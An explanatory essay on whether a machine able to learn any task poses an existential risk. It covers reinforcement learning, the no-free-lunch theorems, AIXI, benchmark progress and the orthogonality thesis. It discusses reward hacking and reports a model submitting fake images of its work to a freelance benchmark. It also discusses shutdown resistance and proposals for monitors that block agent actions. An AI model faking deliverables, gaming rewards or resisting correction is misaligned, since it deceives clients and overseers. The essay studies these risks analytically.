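# Is a Machine That Can Learn Anything an Existential Threat?

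## What is a machine that can learn anything, and what is an existential threat?

A general learner is a machine that can learn to perform any task a person could learn, given experience of it. A program that plays superb chess but can't learn anything else doesn't qualify, nor does a machine that has a thousand built-in skills but can't gain another. Two companies, Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, have raised about $4 billion between them to build something close to a general learner. Some researchers think such a machine could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Others think these researchers are wrong to see a tool as a rival.

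### Knowing every job and learning every job

The goal of AI research is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often take to mean a system that can already do whatever a person can do. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist at OpenAI before he founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, thinks the term is misleading. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the term began as a reaction against "narrow" AI, such as chess and checkers programs that could each do only one thing. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, came later. More pre-training made a model better at nearly everything, which fit the idea that a general intelligence can already do whatever a person can.

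By that standard, Sutskever pointed out, a human being is not an AGI. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning. So the superintelligence he has in mind is "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who knows little and whom you send out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release into the economy would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever said yes. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years.

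Sutskever also described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the AI models of the time resembled the first. A contest result hardly separates the two students, because it measures what each can do on the day. To measure how well someone or something learns, you also have to know how much experience it needed.

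A newly built general learner might know nothing about viruses or power grids, and testing its knowledge then would give little idea of how dangerous its abilities could be a year later. But learning takes time and computing power. Sutskever expects companies to specialise for that reason, since once one firm's AI has mastered litigation, rivals may not want to repeat the investment. Patel replied that a single company could put a copy of its learner into every job, and the copies could pool what they learned.

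Sutskever uses "superintelligence" for a system that can learn anything, even before it has done the learning. The word more commonly means a system more capable than people in virtually all domains. A general learner would reach that level, if at all, only after learning a great deal.

### The master algorithm and the superlearner

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, came at the idea from the side of method. Writing in 2018, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, he sorted machine learning into five families:

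- Evolutionary algorithms copy natural selection. A laboratory at Columbia University mixes and mutates the designs of its best crawling robots over thousands of generations.
- Deep learning adjusts the strength of the connections in a network of simplified neurons.
- Analogy-based methods solve a new problem by finding similar ones in memory.
- Symbolic learners run deduction backwards. Given that Socrates is human and mortal, they propose that humans are mortal, then check other humans.
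- Bayesian learners give each hypothesis a starting probability and shift it as data come in.

Each family does well where another does badly, and Domingos wants to unite them in a "master algorithm" that could learn everything that can be extracted from data. Some of his comparisons are out of date. He thought deep learning was poor at commonsense knowledge and reasoning. But in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers on trial-and-error learning, describe language models, which are products of deep learning, as solving physics problems and diagnosing medical issues. His definition of the master algorithm has held up better, and it implies that the algorithm cannot learn what the data do not contain.

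David Silver wants to remove that limit by having the machine make its own data. He led reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error branch of the field, at Google DeepMind, and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January 2026 that he had left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Silver objects that language models depend on what humans already know. The standard illustration is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to the win. Human judges scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked it down.

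AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, shows how much of its own experience a machine can produce. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Descriptions of Silver's company differ in how much they promise. In the UK government's April 2026 announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, an official of the state's AI investment fund describes a "superlearner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience. The British Business Bank, which put $20 million into the company's $1.1 billion first funding round, writes that the superlearner "can discover all knowledge from its own experience". The bank's claim is much larger, and AlphaGo and AlphaProof are evidence only that a machine can discover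 new knowledge. Investors still valued the company at $5 billion in the April round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

The three descriptions differ in where the learning comes from. Domingos's algorithm could in principle learn in isolation from a collection of records. Sutskever's student has to learn by working a job among people, and Silver's superlearner has to act, if only in a simulator, and observe the results. Mathematicians have proved limits on what any one learner can do, but none of these three needs to master every logically possible problem.

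### Learning to run a greenhouse

Suppose a grower wants a machine to run her greenhouse. She could give it records of how far skilled growers opened the vents at different temperatures and humidity levels. The machine adjusts itself until its answers match theirs. This is learning from examples, and pre-training on text is a much larger case of it. The machine picks up the growers' bad habits along with their skill, and it can't learn from the records that a setting nobody tried would have grown better tomatoes.

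In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. *Control of nonlinear, complex and black-boxed greenhouse system with reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a very simple version. The greenhouse is simulated, in a place so harsh that conditions inside become harmful to the plants within ten hours. At each step the program receives seven readings, including temperature, air and soil humidity, and plant height, then picks from eight actions, such as turning on a fan, opening a curtain or watering. It gets a reward of +1 for every hour the greenhouse remains viable. When conditions fail, the run ends and a new one begins.

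The standard vocabulary fits this case easily. The program is an agent, a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from: here the air, the soil, the plants and the weather. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next action from what it has observed. In symbols, if *s* is the set of readings and *a* the action, the policy is a function π with *a* = π(*s*). The total reward for a run of *T* hours is

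*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, with *t* = *T*,

and since each *r* is 1 in this greenhouse, *R* is just the number of hours it lasted. Training changes the numbers inside π so that *R* goes up on average. At first the actions are close to random. Opening the curtain cools the air, but it also alters the humidity and thins out the pesticide. Nobody has to explain this to the program, because policies that ignore it earn less.

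An agent also has to try actions it has no reason yet to favour. In *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025), a study of lettuce growing, the training method adds a reward for varied actions, which keeps the agent from settling too early on a passable routine. Failed experiments in a real greenhouse can ruin crops, so most training takes place in simulators. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) presents a simulator that runs 17 times faster than the model it is based on.

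Reward often arrives late. If an agent is rewarded only when the tomatoes sell, it has one number to judge thousands of choices by. The simple solution, as Sutskever described it to Patel, is to score the whole attempt at the end and apply that score to every action along the way. A quicker method adds a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the end. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

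Growers want a greenhouse to do more than survive. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021), which deals with a real tomato greenhouse with 22 kinds of measurement and 6 kinds of control, uses net profit per square metre as the reward, which is income from the crop minus the cost of electricity, heat, carbon dioxide, water and upkeep. This is much closer to what growers want, but it is still a proxy reward, meaning a reward that is used in training and only approximates what people want. Profit per square metre leaves out worker safety, for example, and it can also rise for the wrong reasons. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) lists several explanations for a small gain in a profit-like reward, including healthier plants, good weather and a shortcut in the use of the screens.

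Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner earns a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not want. They call a system misaligned when it has goals that people would reject if they understood them. The two are easily confused. A greenhouse controller that exploits a quirk in its screens has hacked its reward, but it would be odd to say it has a goal that anyone could object to.

The controller is not a general learner either. It has only eight actions to choose from, so no amount of practice would teach it to set a broken arm. Silver and Sutton want agents that interact with the world in many more ways. These agents would run code, use a computer as a person does, steer a telescope or a robotic arm, and learn continuously over years. An agent must be able to do many kinds of things to learn many kinds of things, and this is a large part of why the subject worries people.

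### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it roughly this way in 2002. Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from other disasters. The Black Death was among the worst disasters in history, killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two hundred years. If a faulty learning machine ran a whole country's greenhouses and ruined a year's harvest, people could starve, but the country could recover as long as the survivors could turn the machine off and plant again.

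Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they survive. It could be violent or comfortable. Sutskever described to Patel a future in which everyone has an AI that earns their money, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report, and they tell it to keep going. He said such a person "is no longer a participant" and called the position precarious. People in that position would be dependent but not disempowered as long as they could still take back the decisions, and they might not notice when they lost that ability.

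An improbable threat can still deserve attention. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) opens with the physicists preparing the first atomic test in 1945. One of them wondered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for a general learner, so arguments about its danger can't rest on a similar calculation.

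### How old the worry is

Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He expected that once machines had begun to think, they would outstrip human powers before long and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines could come to surpass people in a paper he wrote in 1964 and published in 1965. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage that made the paper famous. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid growth in capability when AI improves AI. He wrote that the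 first machine of this kind would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." jefftk, who had just attended a protest for AI regulation when he wrote his post, thinks Good feared that humanity would destroy itself without such a machine. jefftk adds that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027.

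### What the case for danger has to show

Turing and Good moved quickly from a clever machine to a machine in charge. Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true of the same machine:

1. It can learn enough. It has to master whatever skills the harm would take, and nobody will have taught it most of them on purpose.
2. It comes to aim at something harmful. Training might leave it misaligned, or a person might simply give it a harmful goal.
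3. It gets the means, such as money, equipment, access to other computers, or people willing to help. Here many writers appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that some sub-goals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal.
4. People fail to correct it. They notice too late, or cannot agree to act, or find that it resists. The shutdown problem is the problem of building a competent agent that lets people switch it off.

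Sceptics attack each of the four points. Some doubt that any machine will learn as broadly as people do. Domingos thinks that learning machines "have no will of their own". Others accept that a machine could learn broadly and have a bad aim, but deny that it could gain control of laboratories or armies through cleverness alone, or expect people to notice the danger and switch it off in time. The argument depends on all four points, so a sceptic needs to refute only one to defeat it.

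## How much could one machine learn, and how far have today's systems got?

Mathematicians have proved that no machine can learn everything. Practical limits matter more for safety: how many attempts the machine needs, how long each attempt takes, and whether it can get feedback on how it did.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the best-known limits on learning, called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. An unknown rule determines which kinds taste good. Each kind either tastes good or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner tastes six kinds and has to predict whether the other two taste good.

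The six tastings eliminate all but four of the rules. Suppose the learner predicts that the first untasted bowl is bad and the second is good:

| What the true rule says of the two bowls | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| bad, bad | 1 |
| bad, good | 0 |
| good, bad | 2 |
| good, good | 1 |

That makes four mistakes in eight predictions, or half. Any other pair of predictions gives the same four numbers in a different order. The results of the tastings don't change this either, so the average over all 256 rules is also one half. A learner that has tasted six bad bowls and expects the next to be bad does no better on average than one that expects it to be good, or one that tosses a coin.

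The weak point is the averaging, which counts every rule as equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show how strange this is in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Even if the sky has been blue for the last thousand years, equal weighting makes it just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Past experience in such a world tells you nothing about new cases, so it is unsurprising that nobody can learn there. Wolpert replied that his critics had to justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it was Wolpert who had to justify choosing equal weights.

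A weaker version of the theorem needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well. This happens, for example, when the true rule contradicts the first learner's predictions on every unseen case. A learner that always predicts that rule, whatever data it gets, will score perfectly. So every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others, and it will fail where the world doesn't match that bias.

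This rules out a machine that can learn literally anything. But a general learner only has to learn what a person could, and people have biases too. The theorem gives no reason to think a machine couldn't have biases as useful as ours.

### Why the real world is easier

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert's look back at his own results, explains that a learner's performance on new cases depends on how well its expectations match the rules that actually hold in the world. One learner could therefore cover many subjects if those subjects had enough structure in common.

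Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world data have structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record. Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. Averaging over all possible rules therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, whereas real datasets compress well.

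In their most striking experiment, the researchers gave image-recognition networks tables of figures on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They arranged each table as if it were a picture, although neighbouring "pixels" had nothing to do with each other. The networks still fitted the correct labels more easily than random ones. The researchers also proved limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of their performance. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

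This is good evidence that a preference for simple patterns helps in subjects that look unrelated, but it falls far short of showing that one network could learn every human job. Unlike the data on clicks and flight delays, most of what a nurse or a site manager learns does not come in tables with the right answers included.

### The best learner on paper

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out what a learner would do if it took the preference for simplicity to its limit. It would consider every computer program that could have produced the data so far and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a ten-bit program would get 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit one. As new data arrived, it would discard any program that contradicted it and predict what comes next by combining the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. If some program generates the sequence, the number of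 wrong predictions can't exceed a fixed multiple of that program's length.

Even this kind of learner needs suitable experience. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. The inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is always the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every answer is 0, so the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will very probably find the right rule. A cleverer learner couldn't repair the same defect in greenhouse records from growers who never opened a vent at night.

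Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent called AIXI, which he sums up in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012). AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses its action in cycle *k* by this formula, where the curly braces show what each "max" or Σ ranges over:

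*a*ₖ = arg max{*a*ₖ} Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ{*q*} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

It is easiest to read from the right:

- Each *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum takes in only those programs that, given AIXI's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards in question, both the past ones and the imagined future ones.
- 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is Solomonoff's weight, so short programs count for more.
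- (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ{*or*} adds up the possible responses of the environment, weighted by how plausible the programs make them.
- Each "max" assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at that later point too.
- "arg max" returns the action that leads to the highest score, rather than the score.

Suppose AIXI runs a greenhouse and has one action left, and only two programs fit everything it has observed so far. A ten-bit program gives a reward of 1 for opening the vent and 0 for leaving it shut. A twelve-bit program does the reverse. Opening the vent scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, and leaving it shut scores 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, so AIXI opens the vent. If it had more actions left and received a reward of 0, it would permanently rule out the ten-bit program.

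Hutter wrote that AIXI "would be able to learn any learnable task", but the theorems he could point to were weaker. They show that AIXI comes to predict the results of its own actions correctly, and that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They also show that a modified version eventually earns as much reward, in environments where this is possible, as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

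However, nobody can build AIXI. Applying the formula requires knowing what every program would output, and some programs run for ever without producing anything more. No general method can identify all such programs, a limit known as the halting problem. At best, a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there is no way to know when it has settled. Rougher approximations can be run, and by 2012 one had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

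### What AIXI's starting assumptions can do to it

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's starting weights, its prior, depend on the language too. This hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor, because a change of language adds at most a constant to the limit on its errors. Hutter and his colleague Jan Leike found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such protection. For any policy a computer could follow, however silly, they construct a "dogmatic prior". It puts a very high weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to that policy, but gives zero reward for ever once it deviates.

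AIXI then has good reason to conform, and conforming never gives it evidence against the threat. With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof lets us choose a small number ε and build the prior so that AIXI expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating. If ε is 0.01, that is about 0.0099, so AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if a better policy would earn close to 1. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees what happens next whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

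Leike and Hutter also show that every policy meets Hutter's second standard when the comparison covers all computable environments. Meeting it therefore means very little, because an agent that repeats one action forever meets it as easily as AIXI does.

The dogmatic prior is deliberately perverse, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce a similar one. But nobody has satisfactorily defined which programming languages count as natural for AIXI. Extra exploration helps, because an agent that sometimes breaks its own rules can discover that doing so is harmless, though sometimes breaking them is disastrous.

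Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked at that case in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define an agent's death as the point at which the environment stops sending it anything, after which it takes no more actions. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends towards zero as it survives, even in a dangerous environment.

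Suppose AIXI starts out thinking that a safe environment and one with a 10% chance of death at every step are equally likely, and the dangerous one is real. The chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent survives them, it will put the probability that it is safe at 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%, even though its chance of dying at the next step is still 10%. The only possible evidence for the dangerous environment was the agent's own death, after which it couldn't update its beliefs.

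The result is limited because the false confidence comes from surviving real risks. An agent that never steps off a cliff gathers no evidence that cliffs are safe, so it can go on treating the jump as deadly. Humans also gain false confidence from surviving risks, and a learner that could watch other machines fail would have better evidence than its own survival. Still, this tendency is worrying in any machine that has to learn about rare disasters by trial and error.

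### How long would the trials take?

AIXI has unlimited computing power, but a real learner has a limited amount with which to work through its trials. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, gives a sense of how many trials that can mean. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess from the rules alone. It played 44 million training games against itself in nine hours, or roughly 1,400 a second. It lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

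A person playing one game a day would need about 120,000 years to play 44 million games. A million copies of a program, each playing one game a day and pooling what they learned, would need 44 days. This is why some people fear that a general learner could pick up a skill far faster than any person, even if it learned much less from each attempt.

A million copies would need a million places to practise, though. A computer can easily hold a million chessboards, but a million greenhouses would be expensive to build. Learning also has to happen partly in sequence, because a player needs to improve before it can discover what its improved play gets wrong. AlphaZero adjusted its network 700,000 times during training. A million copies that each finished one game a day would get only 44 rounds of fresh experience, and every game in a round would come from a player that hadn't yet learned from the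 others. Nobody knows whether 44 rounds would be enough.

Learning takes longer when each trial lasts more than a day. With a crop that needs six months to grow, 44 rounds would take 22 years, however many greenhouses the learner had. Simulation avoids this delay only when someone understands the process well enough to write the simulator. AlphaZero had the exact rules of the games it played, but no one has such rules for an economy or a new virus. Some experiments are also too dangerous to repeat at all, and a machine attempting a takeover would get no practice runs.

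Learning also depends on feedback, which is quick and certain in chess. Sutskever told Patel that a language model learns relatively little for the computing power it uses when it gets its score only at the end of a long problem. Feedback on much human work is even slower, and a town planner may never find out whether another road would have been better. Feedback can also be wrong, which can lead to reward hacking.

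All of these limits shrink if the machine can learn from fewer trials, which researchers call sample efficiency. People are good at this. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no score after each manoeuvre, because, according to Sutskever, new drivers already have a sense of how badly they are doing. He thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

One explanation is that evolution did much of the learning for us. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He finds it much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. Since people learn those well too, he suspects the human brain has a better way of learning, which a machine could in principle copy. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which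 would make the brain's method harder to copy. If he is right about the better method, the 120,000 years reflect how AlphaZero learns, and we can infer very little from them about the machine he wants to build.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better measures of what AI agents can do for a paying client. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the index, it consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. People compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

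When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for the other models compared. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, where none of the others reached 40%.

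These are very large gains for thirteen months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published that February, said that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It also called AI performance "jagged", because systems that answered expert science questions could fail to count the objects in a picture. The half-hour figure is now well out of date, but performance is still jagged. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

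Progress in mathematics has been faster. In February the notable achievement was gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which are hard but have known answers. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the counterexample, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace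 problem?* (2026).

These proofs are evidence that a system trained on human writing can do more than rearrange it. But mathematics suits machines unusually well. It is much closer to chess than to running a hospital, in that a proof checker can test an attempt quickly, a failed attempt harms nobody, and the machine can try again as often as its owner will pay for.

The freelance projects are a better guide to messy work, and they show how hard it is to supply feedback on it. AI judges tested as replacements for the index's human judges overrated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model itself. If a company trained agents using judges like these, the agents would learn to produce convincing fakes.

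None of these results measures learning directly. The index, like a programming contest, leaves out how much practice the agent needed. Part of the July improvement came from a second agent that inspected the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for changes. This improves the finished work, but it doesn't mean the system will do the next project better. Training changes the numbers inside a language model, and it normally ends before customers use the model. After that, the model can still pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, and it can keep notes. Patel's standard for learning is more demanding. He pointed out that a junior researcher absorbs a mentor's way of thinking by talking and looking at code, without anyone first designing graded exercises.

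A proper test of a general learner would give it a hundred real jobs in a trade that was new to it, along with the clients' comments. The test would measure how much better it did on the last ten jobs than on the first ten, and whether it still had the skill a month later. A system whose score rose from 5% to 60% would be closer to Sutskever's student than one that scored 41% throughout.

The distinction may matter less than it seems if the worry is dangerous abilities. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% came from companies building new models and better tools around them, and AI itself may speed up that process. A company and its models can together gain new skills quickly even if no model learns on the job. But a company can test a new model before releasing it, whereas tests of a machine that learned continually would soon be out of date.

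## Would a learner have goals of its own?

Pedro Domingos's main reason for not fearing his master algorithm is that computers have no will of their own. His argument in Scientific American runs roughly like this:

1. People program the goal that drives an AI algorithm, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport.
2. The goal stays the same while the machine gets better at reaching it, because the algorithm discards solutions that make no progress towards it.
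3. People can check that the results meet their objectives, and that the machine keeps to constraints such as the rules of the road.
4. So people have as little reason to fear an attack from a learning machine as from their own hands.

Domingos still holds much the same view. In TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, he responds to a guest who had warned of doom within a year, and calls AI a tool that can enhance human abilities. His conversation on London Futurists' *Against pausing AI research* covered the idea that incompetent AI is a greater risk than competent AI. It also covered the awkward comparisons that humans tamed wolves into dogs that pose no threat to us, but also pursue goals that run against their own genetic drives.

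### A will and a goal

Domingos is probably right that a learner wouldn't have drives like ours. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun explain that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They also write that intelligence doesn't in itself produce a drive to dominate.

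A learner could pursue an outcome people dislike without any malice. A chess program has no wish to humiliate you, but it will take your queen whenever that improves its position. A machine has a goal in this sense if it chooses actions for their results and chooses different ones when something gets in the way. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

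Domingos himself gives a counterexample. He warns that AIs are liable to take instructions too literally, and advises against telling a self-driving car to get you to the airport on time at all costs. That car could be dangerous to ride in even though it would have no will of its own.

His point about checking holds for a route to the airport, since anyone can read a map, but it is weaker for work the checker doesn't understand. Expert commentators wrongly thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and people can also wrongly approve a bad plan.

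The weakest premise is that people program the goal. In reinforcement learning, people write the reward, and training adjusts the policy until it gets a high reward. Whatever goal the policy ends up pursuing is a by-product of training.

### Does a smarter machine have better goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Zador and LeCun in effect agree, writing that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself.

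AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, illustrates the thesis because its formula separates learning about the environment from adding up rewards. AIXI would learn to raise the grower's profit if its reward channel carried that figure, and it would learn just as cleverly to kill plants if somebody rewired the channel to carry the number of dead plants.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the scenario that usually goes with the thesis, in which a machine sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and turns people into paperclips. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and unlike anything an advanced society would invent and put in charge. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning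 with this one.

"Oblivious" conflates not knowing with not caring. A paperclip maker could know that people don't want to be turned into paperclips, and use that knowledge to hide its plans. Someone who calls it stupid is judging its goal, which gives no reason to think it would plan badly. Pinker has a stronger argument when he says that nobody would build such a machine and give it power. But that is a prediction about what companies will do on purpose, and it gives little reassurance if their machines can end up with goals they didn't choose.

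Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out that killing people is wrong. This holds only if moral truths exist and any mind that knows them is moved by them. The second condition looks doubtful even for humans, since a good con artist often understands how much the victim will suffer and goes ahead anyway.

Some combinations of ability and goal are impossible. A mind that wants only to forget everything won't stay intelligent for long, and a thermostat can't aim to honour a treaty. Bostrom allows for such cases by including the words "more or less" in his statement of the thesis.

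A bigger problem for people who rely on the orthogonality thesis is that it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A brilliant chemist could be a poisoner, but that doesn't tell us how many chemists are. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) recalls an earlier essay in which he argued that the thesis "held no weight", at a time when it seemed to be a core motivation for many predictions of doom. The thesis does remove the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it. But to find out which goals a learner is likely to have, we have to look at how people build and train it.

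### Machines that only answer questions

One way to avoid bad goals is to build a machine that doesn't act. Solomonoff's ideal learner only predicts, while AIXI chooses actions for the reward they will bring. A greenhouse could use either kind of program. A controller opens the vents and is scored in training on what happens to the crop. A forecaster estimates tomorrow's humidity and is scored only on accuracy, so nothing in its training favours one level of humidity over another.

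The separation between forecasting and acting can break down. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a crop will fail, and the grower reads this and stops watering, which makes the forecast come true. If the company trains the forecaster on results like that, it will reinforce forecasts that cause their own success, and the forecaster will have started to act through the grower.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single powerful agent. One service would translate, another would design circuits, and another would look for faults in the designs. Each would have a bounded task with limited time and resources, and would finish when it delivered the result. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could come to do any job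 a person can learn without containing any agent that plans beyond its current task.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a stricter design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that might account for the data. A second part would use those theories to answer questions, and both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to cure a disease. A company could also use the system to screen its agents' actions. The system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the company's software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

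The threshold would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes a million actions, and each carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

The usual reply to Drexler and Bengio is that agents are worth more. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists economic value first among its reasons to expect goal-directed AI. A grower would rather have a machine that opens the vents at three in the morning than one that only predicts she will want them open. Companies already sell agents, and the Remote Labor Index exists because clients will pay for finished work. It would also be easy to turn a good predictor into an agent, with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would raise profit most and carries that action out.

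A learner has another reason to act, because acting gets it better data. A predictor can recommend experiments for people to run, but then it learns only as fast as people can run them. Silver's superlearner is meant to try things for itself. So predictors and agents do differ, and someone could build a useful predictor that is safe, but this would protect everyone only if nobody else built an agent.

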